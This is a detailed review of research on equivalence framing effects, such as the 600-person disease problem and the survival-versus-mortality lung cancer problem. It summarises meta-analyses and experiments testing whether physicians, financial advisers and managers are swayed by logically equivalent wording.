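# Equivalence framing effects on expert decision makers

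## What an equivalence framing effect is and how it is measured

An equivalence framing effect occurs when people judge or choose differently depending on which of two logically equivalent descriptions they read. "90% of patients survive this operation" and "10% of patients die" give the same information, yet the operation tends to look better to people who read the first sentence. Psychologists have documented such effects since the early 1980s, mostly in students and members of the public. Experts also act on figures that can be worded either way, including physicians, judges, accountants, managers, and the engineers and auditors who read an AI system's failure rate before approving its release. Testing whether expertise protects any of them requires a strict definition of the effect and an estimate of its usual size in people without special training.

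The effect violates description invariance, the principle that a preference between options should not change when the options are described in a different but equivalent way. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) treats invariance as the least disputed assumption in the standard theory of rational choice. Theorists had already relaxed other assumptions to fit how people behave. Some models drop transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and many drop the rule that a chooser should ignore whatever stays the same under every option, but all of them keep invariance. Under Tversky and Kahneman's test of equivalence, two descriptions present the same problem if the decision maker would agree, on reflection, that they do.

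### The 600-person disease problem

The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read the outcomes as lives saved (a gain frame), while a second group of 155 read the same outcomes as deaths (a loss frame).

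| Frame | Option | Wording | Expected result | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A (sure) | 200 people will be saved | 200 live, 400 die | 72% |
| Gain | B (gamble) | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that none will | 200 live, 400 die | 28% |
| Loss | C (sure) | 400 people will die | 200 live, 400 die | 22% |
| Loss | D (gamble) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 200 live, 400 die | 78% |

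The expected number of survivors under B is 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200, the same as under A. The expected number of deaths under D is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600 = 400, the same as under C. If 400 of the 600 people die, 200 survive. A and C therefore describe the same programme in different words, and so do B and D.

Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that preferring A to B is not a mistake in itself. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives might give a utility of 1 to saving everyone, 0.5 to saving 200 and 0 to saving nobody. The sure programme then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the gamble 1/3. But that person should also prefer C to D, since C and D have the same outcomes as A and B. The mistake is to switch preference when only the wording changes. The sure programme received 72% of the choices in one wording and 22% in the other, a framing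 gap of 50 percentage points. In their report of the original experiment, Tversky and Kahneman add in a single sentence that they had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Readers tend to take a world in which all 600 die as the reference point when the options are described with "saved", and a world in which nobody dies when they are described with "die".

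A simple curve shows how the preference flips. Let the value of a gain of x lives be √x, and the value of a loss of x lives be −2√x. (The square root and the 2 are only illustrative.)

- In the gain frame, the sure programme is worth √200 ≈ 14.1. The gamble is worth 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2. The sure programme wins.
- In the loss frame, the sure programme is worth −2 × √400 = −40. The gamble is worth 2/3 × (−2 × √600) ≈ −32.7. The gamble wins, because it is less bad.

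The reversal comes entirely from the bend in the curve. Loss aversion (the extra steepness for losses) doesn't contribute, because removing the factor of 2 changes the loss-frame values to −20 and −16.3, which still favors the gamble. If a straight line then replaces the curve, both comparisons end in a tie, 200 against 200 and −400 against −400.

Prospect theory also replaces each stated probability with a decision weight. People underweight moderate and high probabilities, while certainty keeps its full weight of 1. If a stated chance of 2/3 counts as only 0.6, the value of the gamble in the loss frame rises from −32.7 to about −29.4, while the sure loss stays at −40. The weights therefore add to the effect of the value curve.

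Expertise could matter under this theory, because Tversky and Kahneman hold that the frame a person adopts depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's own norms and habits. Their 1986 paper describes two ways to satisfy invariance: translating every description into one standard form before evaluating it, or valuing outcomes and probabilities in direct proportion to their size. An epidemiologist who converts every figure into deaths per thousand would satisfy it the first way, and an actuary who ranks options by expected value would satisfy it the second. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that most people do neither unprompted. Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account in which people reduce the options to a simple gist such as "some live" against "maybe none live", explains the effect of experience differently.

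### Three kinds of framing task

Researchers use the word "framing" for quite different tasks. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) argued that this caused the mixed results in the literature, and sorted the tasks into three kinds.

In risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, both described in terms of either gains or losses. Their choice measures their willingness to take a risk. For example, a company director might choose between a restructuring plan that will certainly save 2,000 of 6,000 jobs and a plan with a one-third chance of saving all of them. A second director chooses between the same two plans, but reads that the first will certainly lose 4,000 jobs and the second has a two-thirds chance of losing all 6,000.

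Attribute framing concerns one property of one thing, and researchers measure how favourably people evaluate it. An audit partner might rate the reliability of a financial control that "worked in 97% of tests" or "failed in 3% of tests". This task involves no risky choice, so prospect theory's account of risk does not apply. Kühberger reports that most researchers favour a simpler explanation, in which a positive label calls up positive associations and a negative label calls up negative ones.

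In goal framing, a message recommends an action by describing either the benefit of taking it or the harm of not taking it. For example, nurses might read on a hospital poster that cleaning their hands protects patients from infection, or that failing to clean them exposes patients to infection. Both versions encourage hand cleaning, and the experimenter measures which persuades more people. Goal frames are often only loosely equivalent, because the benefit of acting and the harm of not acting may not be the same fact. The meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews also found very small and mostly non-significant differences in persuasion. Evidence about experts therefore mainly concerns risky-choice and attribute framing.

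### Descriptions that look equivalent but are not

Two descriptions are equivalent only if a reader could work out each one from the other. Plenty of wording that affects professional judgment fails this test, especially in medicine, where reports of a treatment's benefit often give a relative figure.

Suppose that 6% of patients die under the old treatment and 4% under a new one. The absolute reduction in risk is 2 percentage points. The relative risk reduction, which expresses the fall as a share of the starting risk, is 2/6, or one third. "Mortality falls from 6% to 4%" and "survival rises from 94% to 96%" are equivalent, since a reader can get from one to the other by subtracting from 100. "A third fewer deaths" is true of the same data, but the starting risk has dropped out, and no arithmetic will bring it back:

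| Change in mortality | Relative reduction | Deaths avoided per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | one third | 200 |
| 6% to 4% | one third | 20 |
| 0.6% to 0.4% | one third | 2 |

Relative and absolute risk figures are equivalent only if the relative figure comes with a baseline. "A third fewer deaths than the present 6%" gives the same information as stating both death rates, but "a third fewer deaths" leaves the reader to guess the baseline. A physician who likes a new treatment better after reading only "a third fewer deaths" than after reading both rates has therefore not violated description invariance. An experiment that compares a relative figure without a baseline to absolute figures can show that physicians misread risk statistics, but it does not test equivalence framing.

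Selective emphasis is also often called framing. In an example Kühberger takes from the political scientist James Druckman, a speaker can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a public expense. Each version emphasizes a different consideration, and a reader may reasonably weigh the two differently. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 in which about 60% used emphasis frames and only about 20% used equivalent ones, so a general claim that "framing works" rests largely on studies that don't test invariance.

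Adding a fact to only one version also spoils the comparison, though less obviously. If one version reads "90% survive, and the unit performs 400 of these operations a year" and the other reads "10% die", any difference in the answers may come from the added fact. Some researchers doubt that even the textbook versions are equivalent, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200".

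### One frame or both

In a between-participants design, each person sees only one frame, and the experimenter compares randomly assigned groups. The disease problem was first tested this way. The design resembles ordinary professional life, where a report arrives in only one wording, but it cannot identify the individuals whose choices would have changed with the wording. In the disease problem, 72% chose the sure programme when it was described in lives saved and 22% when it was described in deaths. These figures only set limits on the share of people affected. If the two groups were alike, at least 50% of people would choose the sure programme in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. The share could be as high as 72%, if all of the 22% who chose the sure programme in the loss frame would have gambled in the gain frame. Kühberger writes that about three quarters of the original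 participants showed the effect, but none of them answered both versions.

In a within-participants design, each person sees both frames, often with other tasks or several days in between. The experimenter can then count how many people reverse their answers, and needs fewer participants to detect a difference. But participants may notice the repetition and make their answers agree. Tversky and Kahneman found that people obey the rules of rational choice when they can see that a rule applies. In one of their problems, 150 respondents made two choices side by side, and 73% picked a pair of bets that together offered a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. They could have picked a pair that offered a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better on both counts. When the experimenters showed another group the combined bets, all 86 people chose the better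 pair.

A small gap in a within-participants study of professionals could therefore mean two things. Wording may not affect them, or they may recognise that the descriptions are equivalent when they see both but still be swayed when they see only one. Between-participants results are a better guide to how a single report affects its reader.

### From percentage points to effect sizes

For choices, the framing gap is the easiest measure to read, and it can show an effect even when the majority chooses the same option in both frames. Kühberger gives an invented example in which 10 of 30 people take the sure option in the gain frame and 3 of 30 do in the loss frame. The gap is 23 points and statistically significant, though most people gamble in both frames. Peters and Levin observe that later experiments did not always repeat the full reversal of 1981, but that the general shift towards risk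 in the loss frame is among the most solid findings in the field. A panel of experts can therefore show a framing effect even if its majority reaches the same verdict in both frames.

Researchers compare studies that use different scales by converting their results into a standardised effect size. For ratings, they usually use Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. An average of 7 in one frame and 6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2, gives d = 0.5. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the counterpart is Cohen's h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, which is about 1.05 for the original 72% and 22%.

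The formula r = d / √(d² + 4) roughly converts d back into a gap between two proportions centred on 50%, so a d of 0.5 corresponds to about 24 points, or 38% against 62%. The conversion is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where the same gap is a larger effect. A 10-point gap is an h of 0.20 between 45% and 55%, but 0.42 between 2% and 12%. Since professionals sometimes agree almost unanimously on the right course, studies of them need to report both the gap in percentage points and the effect size.

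### How large the effect usually is

Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 papers, with about 30,000 participants in all, and found an average d of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the data with p-curve, a method that uses only statistically significant results. A real and sizeable effect produces many very small p-values and few just below 0.05, so the effect size can be estimated from the distribution of p-values. This estimate should not depend on unpublished studies that found no significant effect. The reanalysis raised the estimate to 0.52, although corrections for publication bias usually lower it.

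The rise is not enough to support Kühberger's inference that framing research has no publication bias. *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* (Van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) showed that p-curve overestimates effects when the true effect varies moderately or strongly from study to study, and the estimates in Steiger and Kühberger's own data ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the task and design. Correcting for publication bias usually lowers an estimate, and it did so in a neighbouring field. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on the framing of moral judgments and found a d of 0.50 in between-participants designs, which fell to 0.22 after the correction.

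Projects that reported their results regardless of outcome provide better support for a figure above 0.5. In the Many Labs replication project, laboratories ran a common set of experiments and pooled all the results, and the risky-choice framing effect was d = 0.60. An international survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries, which also included the disease problem, found an effect of h = 0.61.

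DeKay and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, tested how much the effect depends on the particular story and numbers. A metastudy consists of many tiny experiments, each using a different combination of features from a large set of possibilities. Theirs varied what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the outcome, the probabilities and their format, and the order and layout of the options. Across three metastudies with 2,338 participants, the effect appeared under almost every variation, and the gap averaged about 26 points.

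| Evidence on risky-choice framing | Reported size | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis | d = 0.31 | about 15 (converted) |
| The same data, reanalysed by Steiger and Kühberger | d = 0.52 | about 25 (converted) |
| Many Labs | d = 0.60 | about 29 (converted) |
| A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies using disease-type problems | 63% against 41% choosing the sure option | 22 |
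| DeKay and colleagues | average gap | about 26 |

For disease-type problems, a gap of 20 to 30 percentage points is typical, and the 50-point gap reported in 1981 is about twice that. A 20-point gap among professionals is therefore close to the normal effect, even though it looks small next to the 1981 result.

In the metastudies, the gap as much as doubled when a slightly risky option replaced the certain one. Prospect theory predicts the opposite because it gives certainty a special weight, so the worked calculation above cannot be the whole explanation. The gap was also smaller for extreme probabilities, such as 0.01 and 0.99, than for moderate ones. DeKay and Garge examine this pattern further in *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*. For professionals who choose between options that rarely fail, 26 points is therefore probably too high a benchmark.

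Attribute framing has no comparable benchmark. Kühberger knows of no general meta-analysis of it, only one on food, which pooled 25 studies. In those studies, positive wording improved people's attitudes substantially (d = 0.82) but barely changed their intentions (d = 0.05). The effect of framing a percentage on physicians' or auditors' ratings may therefore be larger than its effect on the decisions that follow. The size of the rating difference is most informative when laypeople have answered the same question in the same experiment.

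## Experiments on physicians

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 report discussed physicians in only one sentence. McNeil, Pauker, Tversky and a fourth author published a much fuller test in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), using a real medical dilemma instead of an imaginary epidemic. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 outpatients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer, read statistics on surgery and radiation therapy, and choose between the two.

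### The lung cancer problem

Surgery carried an immediate danger that radiation did not, but more patients were alive five years after surgery than after radiation. The questionnaires gave outcomes for 100 patients at three points in time.

| Time | Alive after surgery | Alive after radiation | Dead after surgery | Dead after radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
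| One year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

People in the survival group read only the "alive" figures, and people in the mortality group read only the equivalent "dead" figures.

Tversky and Kahneman later reported that 18% of respondents preferred radiation in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame, a framing gap of 26 percentage points. They also reported that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among patients. *Puzzle Surgery or Radiation*, a page from the training company Statistics.com, reports figures for physicians from Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In the survival frame 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% in the mortality frame, a gap of 34 points that is larger than the gap for all respondents.

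The 34-point gap needs some caution because it comes second-hand and rests on far fewer than 424 physicians, as McNeil and colleagues also divided their respondents by whether the questionnaire named the two treatments. All three populations liked surgery better when it was named, and when the information came as average life expectancy instead of the percentages alive or dead at each point. The overall gap depends on which versions are counted. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75% versus 58% chose surgery in the same experiment, a gap of only 17 points, probably because they pool more of the versions.

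The physicians also answered as patients, imagining that they had the cancer themselves, so the experiment did not test treatment decisions made for someone else. A physician treating a patient knows the patient's age and general health, has to consider guidelines and the patient's wishes, and may have to justify the choice to colleagues. The physicians in the experiment had only six numbers and their own feelings about an early death to go by. The result shows that medical training does not remove the effect from physicians' personal preferences, but it is much weaker evidence about what they would recommend in the clinic.

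Macchi and Zulato also suspected that some readers misread the mortality figures. The figures are cumulative, so the 32 surgery patients who have died by the end of the first year include the 10 who died during treatment. A reader who misses this may add the figures up, getting 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths per 100 patients for surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 for radiation. Radiation then looks safer, although 12 more patients per 100 have died after five years with radiation than with surgery. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survival figures, since the 68 people alive after a year are plainly among the 90 who survived the operation.

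Macchi and Zulato first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan, 50 each from medicine, statistics and other subjects. In the survival frame, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality frame. The effect was significant in all three groups, including the statistics students. Most participants who read the mortality figures said that something was wrong with the sums, and one worked out both impossible totals but still chose radiation.

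In a second experiment, with 180 students, some participants read a mortality version that counted only the new deaths in each period ("22 more", then "34 more"). The gap was 42 points with the original wording, but the framing effect disappeared with the new wording. Macchi and Zulato acknowledge that earlier attempts to remove the cumulative figures had given mixed results. A framing effect still appeared in one published experiment but not in an unpublished dissertation.

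If the physicians in the 1982 study made the same mistake, part of their 34-point gap came from arithmetic errors, and the wording may have changed their preferences less than the gap suggests. However, the Milan participants were students. Practising physicians have read many more survival tables and may be less likely to make the mistake. A cleaner test of physicians would use a problem that requires no addition.

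### A new drug, rated by doctors and patients

In two mail surveys published together in 2011, researchers in Geneva described a trial in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but caused more digestive side effects, and asked how the new drug compared with the old. They chose at random which description of the results each person received. Replies came from 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recent hospital patients.

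| Description of the results | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did so |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Mortality reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three together | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Only the first two rows differ by an equivalence frame. The gap between them is 16.5 points for doctors and 15.1 points for patients. The Geneva researchers had expected the wording to affect doctors less, since a doctor who reads that 96% survived should easily work out that 4% died. None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant. The effect of the wording also did not vary significantly among the doctors by age, sex, specialty or place of work.

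The doctors were clearly not immune to framing, but the surveys could have missed a real advantage over patients of as much as 10 points. The researchers sent the doctors six versions of the scenario, including two that they had dropped from the patient survey after pretests, so roughly 240 doctors answered each one. If the patients were spread evenly over their four versions, about 280 answered each. With groups of that size, the doctors' gap of 16.5 points has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and the 1.4-point difference between the doctors' and patients' gaps has a margin of about 12 points. The doctors' scenario also differed slightly from the patients' in naming the disease as HIV infection and mentioning statistical significance.

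A doctor may also have a good opinion of a drug without prescribing it, much as attitudes differed from intentions in the food studies. Doctors who prescribe must also consider the cost, the other drugs the patient takes and what has worked before, and any of these might outweigh a difference in wording. The Geneva researchers respond that their task was close to real life, because doctors do read the numerical results of trials and form opinions of new drugs from them. That seems a fair defence of the task as a test of opinions, but a mail survey can't show whether those opinions affect what doctors prescribe.

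The Geneva researchers treated the respondents in the last row, who saw all three descriptions, as fully informed, and measured the bias of each single description against their answers. They needed this benchmark because the trial results alone can't establish whether 52% or 68% is the "right" share of doctors to rate the drug favourably. A doctor might reasonably weigh two extra survivors per hundred against the side effects. Measured against the benchmark, the mortality figures produced no significant bias. The survival figures cut the odds of a favourable rating by more than half (odds ratio 0.45), and the relative figure alone multiplied them by 4.4.

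The full version is a less neutral baseline than it appears, because two of its three descriptions are about deaths and only one is about survivors. Respondents may have answered much like the mortality group because they read mostly about deaths. A version with only survival and mortality rates, in equal number, would have better shown what doctors think when the frame is balanced.

### Why survival figures favoured surgery but not the new drug

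The survival frame made surgery more popular in the lung cancer problem, but it made the new drug less popular in Geneva. These opposite effects follow from the same property of percentages.

A drop from 6 deaths to 4 is the same change as a rise from 94 survivors to 96, but it looks bigger because the numbers are smaller. It cuts deaths by a third, while the rise increases survivors by about 2%. Tversky and Kahneman explained the lung cancer result similarly, saying that a cut in the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems larger than a rise in the survival rate from 90% to 100%. In both experiments, survival figures make the difference in early or overall deaths look smaller. This makes surgery more attractive in the lung cancer problem, where the difference counts against it, and the new drug less attractive in the Geneva experiment, where the difference is its only advantage.

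The square-root curve used earlier to illustrate prospect theory gives a rough estimate of how large the difference between two counts feels. The estimate is the difference between their square roots, and it ignores the extra weight of losses.

| Comparison | Better option | Felt difference in survivors | Felt difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug and old drug | New drug | √96 − √94 ≈ 0.10 | √6 − √4 ≈ 0.45 |
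| Lung cancer, end of treatment | Radiation | √100 − √90 ≈ 0.51 | √10 − √0 ≈ 3.16 |
| Lung cancer, one year | Radiation | √77 − √68 ≈ 0.53 | √32 − √23 ≈ 0.86 |
| Lung cancer, five years | Surgery | √34 − √22 ≈ 1.14 | √78 − √66 ≈ 0.71 |

The five-year row reverses the pattern in the other rows. By then most patients have died under either treatment, so the survivors are the smaller number, and surgery's advantage looks larger in the survival frame. At all three time points, therefore, surgery looks better in the survival frame than in the mortality frame. Adding up the three differences is crude, but it reproduces the reversal, with surgery ahead by 0.1 in the survival frame and radiation ahead by 3.3 in the mortality frame.

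The curve was chosen after the results were known, so it is unsurprising that it fits them, and simple attention to ratios would explain them about as well. But the account also predicts that the framing effect should reverse for a disease that kills nearly everyone, which researchers could test on physicians. If 10% of patients survive with a new drug and 5% with the old one, the survival figures show twice as many survivors, while the mortality figures of 90% and 95% look almost the same. The Geneva surveys can't test this prediction because they described only one trial, with low death rates.

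The direction of the lung cancer result has also puzzled some researchers, because a gain frame makes people cautious in the disease problem but here draws them to surgery, the treatment with the higher immediate risk. Macchi and Zulato describe this as a reverse pattern. It is less strange given that the lung cancer problem has no safe option. No patients die during radiation treatment, but more die within five years than with surgery. Prospect theory's usual prediction is about choices between a certainty and a gamble, so it does not cover a choice between two treatments with different risks at different times.

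### Recommendations for someone else's treatment

Blumenthal-Barby, Bui and Krieger (2014), in *Framing Effects on Physicians' Judgment and Decision Making*, came closer to ordinary practice by asking American internists what they would recommend. Each internist read five short cases, and each case had two versions.

One case concerned contralateral prophylactic mastectomy, the removal of a cancer-free breast from a woman who has had cancer in the other. It described the benefit as either higher survival or lower mortality. In one version, 63.7% of the physicians recommended the operation; in the other, 45.8% did. The conference abstract words the two versions differently in its methods and its results, but the mortality version seems to have produced the higher figure. That would match the Geneva surveys, where a benefit stated as fewer deaths also impressed doctors more.

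Two other cases presented the same information in different forms. In one, 41.7% of the physicians preferred raloxifene to tamoxifen when the risks and benefits of these cancer-preventing drugs were described as gains, compared with 26.6% when they were described as losses. The other case gave a woman's predicted chance of invasive cervical cancer either as a frequency (a number of women out of a total) or as a percentage. Of the physicians who read the frequency, 79.3% recommended a repeat smear test within one to two years, compared with 62.5% of those who read the percentage. The two formats are equivalent, although they do not contrast gains with losses.

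In the remaining two cases, the versions differed in substance. One changed the sex of an intoxicated patient, and the other included or left out the cost of a scan. Neither change made a significant difference, which shows that the physicians didn't simply respond to any change in the text.

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues invited 5,000 internists to take the survey, and only 159 (about 3%) completed it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between versions fair, but the internists who responded may differ from those who didn't in how carefully they read or how much time they had. The statistical evidence for each case is also modest. The three significant p-values were .017, .019 and .027, and none would pass a strict correction for running five tests, which requires a value below .01. The results are credible because all three effects are about the same size as the gap in Geneva,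 which was measured in a far larger sample.

The framing effect may also depend on who the patient is. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski surveyed 190 physicians and found a framing effect when the patients had haemophilia but none when they were intravenous drug users. Physicians who already hold a firm view about a kind of patient may pay less attention to how the statistics are worded. If so, the absence of a framing effect is not always a good sign, because it can result from prejudice.

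### Relative risk and the medical reviews

The experiments described above compare descriptions that carry the same information, but much of the medical literature on "framing" does not. A systematic review published in 1999 found 12 papers reporting randomised trials of how presentation affects doctors' opinions or intentions. Seven compared relative risk reductions with absolute ones, or with the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Only four compared gains with losses, and one compared words with numbers. The review's conclusion about doctors is therefore based more on trials of relative risk, which leaves out the starting risk, than on trials of equivalence framing.

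The reviewers found numerous methodological shortcomings in the trials, and none of the trials had examined what doctors did in practice. In simple cases, doctors thought best of treatments described by a relative reduction or in terms of gains. The finding about gains conflicts with the Geneva result, where survival figures made the drug less impressive. The previous section's arithmetic suggests why. Whether a gain frame makes a treatment look better depends on how common the bad outcome is and which option has the advantage.

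The reviewers also concluded that other considerations could weaken or even cancel the effect, including the risk of doing harm, prior prejudices about a treatment, the size of the benefit, costs, the type of decision and clinical experience. Clinical experience bears on whether expertise protects against framing, but its role is hard to interpret because the review pooled the two kinds of trial. An experienced cardiologist who reads "a third fewer deaths" can supply the missing baseline from memory, so her judgment improves because she has information that a novice lacks. The statement "96% survive" has no missing baseline, so the same experience may not help her.

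*Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, a report of an experiment on physicians, questions whether even specialists always know the baseline risk, particularly for conditions outside their daily practice. Knowing it may not be enough, as the paper also cites earlier evidence that patients and the general public overestimate a relative reduction even when the baseline risk is printed beside it.

The Geneva surveys tested both effects in the same experiment, which makes it possible to separate them. The share of doctors who rated the new drug more effective rose 42 points, from 51.8% with the survival figures to 93.8% with the relative figure. Switching from survival rates to the equivalent mortality rates accounts for 16.5 of these points. The other 25.5 come from replacing the mortality rates with "reduced by a third". Attributing all 42 points to equivalent wording would overstate its effect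 by a factor of about two and a half.

| Physicians' task | Descriptions compared | Shares | Gap in points | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose surgery for oneself (McNeil and colleagues) | Survival and mortality | 84% and 50% | 34 | Yes |
| Rate a new drug (Geneva) | Mortality and survival | 68.3% and 51.8% | 16.5 | Yes |
| Recommend mastectomy (Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues) | Lower mortality and higher survival | 63.7% and 45.8% | 17.9 | Yes |
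| Prefer raloxifene (Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues) | Gains and losses | 41.7% and 26.6% | 15.1 | Yes |
| Repeat a smear test early (Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues) | Frequency and percentage | 79.3% and 62.5% | 16.8 | Yes |
| Rate a new drug (Geneva) | Relative reduction and mortality | 93.8% and 68.3% | 25.5 | No |

Apart from the lung cancer problem, the equivalent frames shifted physicians' responses by 15 to 18 points, less than the 20 to 30 points that laypeople typically show in disease-type problems. The smaller effect seems to come from the type of question, which has no sure option and no gamble, rather than from medical training. The Geneva patients had no such training, and their gap was also 15 points.

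### Experiments since 2020

Recent studies are more varied, and several found no significant effect. Most involve students or trainees. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (2020) reports a trial in which 91 first-year students at the medical school in Split, Croatia, read three short summaries of medical evidence. One group read sentences such as "The treatment was effective for 4 out of 10 people", and the other read that it was ineffective for 6 out of 10. The wording made no significant difference.

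The two descriptions are properly equivalent, and the trial was randomised and double-blind, so the result deserves some weight. But with only about 45 students in each group, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of missing a true effect of half a standard deviation. And since first-year students have hardly begun their training, medical expertise can't explain a null result among them.

The Argentine study *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* (2020) measured framing effects in medical students and residents before and after a course in statistics. Before the course, most of the effects were present in both groups, but the risky-choice effect was not significant among the residents. This could mean that clinical experience helps, or that the sample of about 90 residents was too small to detect the effect. The study also uses the term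 "framing" loosely. Its first framing question, about births in a larger and a smaller hospital, tests whether people understand that small samples vary more and does not involve a pair of equivalent descriptions.

Researchers in emergency medicine use the term "framing effect" even more broadly. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review, illustrates the effect with 90% survival and 10% mortality, then counts three studies as reporting it. In one, researchers found examples in 5 of 10 interviews with clinicians. In another, they observed clinicians at work. The third discusses how the content and order of information may influence parents and staff in neonatal intensive care. A paramedic's account of a patient may well influence what the hospital team thinks, but two different accounts seldom contain the same facts, so such cases are not evidence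 that clinicians violate description invariance.

The recent study with the most experienced participants concerned real patients in intensive care. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* (2022) tested how well doctors and patients' representatives predicted who would die in hospital. The researchers asked about the chance of surviving and about the chance of dying, and scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as at higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

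| Forecaster | AUC when asked about surviving | AUC when asked about dying |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' representatives | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Residents | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Intensive care fellows | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Senior intensive care physicians | 0.85 | 0.79 |

All the doctors did better than chance under both wordings. The representatives did so only when the question was about surviving, and their 0.56 for dying is not reliably better than chance. This looks like the protection that was absent in the Geneva surveys, and the evidence comes from people judging patients they were treating at the time.

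However, the AUC depends only on the order in which a forecaster ranks the patients, so it misses any framing effect that leaves the order unchanged. Suppose a doctor gives three patients survival chances of 80%, 60% and 40%, but when asked about dying, gives the same three 35%, 55% and 75%. The second set of answers implies survival chances of 65%, 45% and 25%, which are 15 points lower, but the ranking and the AUC are the same. The doctors in this study could tell which patients were in greater danger under either wording, but they might still have been more pessimistic under one than the other. A decision to continue or withdraw treatment can depend on the estimate itself as well as on the ranking.

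## Experiments on judges, financial advisers, managers and public officials

The lung cancer and drug problems did not offer physicians a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so researchers could not use them to test whether wording changes an expert's willingness to take a risk. Other professionals do face such choices at work. A bankruptcy judge, for instance, may have to choose between a plan that is certain to repay part of a debt and one that might repay all of it or nothing. Researchers have rewritten the disease problem to fit such work, often keeping its original numbers.

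### Managers and financial advisers

*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,337 working people in Norway, with the hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. Each participant read about a safe option and a risky one, once in a gain frame and once in a loss frame, in random order. Both times they rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

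In three of the experiments, the scenario matched the participants' own work. Financial advisers considered a pension investment, and leaders in local government and at a hospital considered layoffs, a pressing matter during the pandemic. The fourth experiment presented employees and leaders from many organisations with a salary negotiation.

| Participants | Scenario | Average rating, gain frame | Average rating, loss frame | Difference in standard deviations |
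|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers at a trade union | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 | 0.15 |
| 237 people in local government, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 | 0.18 |
| 239 people at a hospital, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 | 0.18 |
| 590 employees and leaders in general | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 | 0.15 |

The loss frame made every group more willing to take the risk. All four differences were statistically significant but small. The values in the last column are comparable to Cohen's d, which is about 0.5 to 0.6 for laypeople in disease-type problems. Values of 0.15 to 0.18 correspond to a framing gap of only 7 to 9 percentage points under the conversion used earlier. On average, all four groups leaned towards the safe option in both frames.

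Because they saw both versions, some participants may have repeated their first answer, but the financial advisers can't have done this very often. Their two ratings correlated at only 0.36, and the published figures imply that the change between frames had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Many advisers therefore moved a long way up or down the scale, and the frame accounts for only a small average shift. In the general sample the correlation was 0.74, so repetition may have hidden more of the effect there. Comparing only the first answers, given before people saw the other wording, would avoid the problem.

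Mayiwar also reports Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and these seem to contradict the significance tests. They slightly favour no framing effect in the first three experiments, and favour an effect by only 1.74 to 1 in the fourth, even though its p-value is below .001. This is probably because the Bayes factors were calculated as if each person's two answers came from two different people. Calculating them that way gives almost exactly the published values for the first and fourth experiments. The p-values take the pairing into account, so they are the better evidence here.

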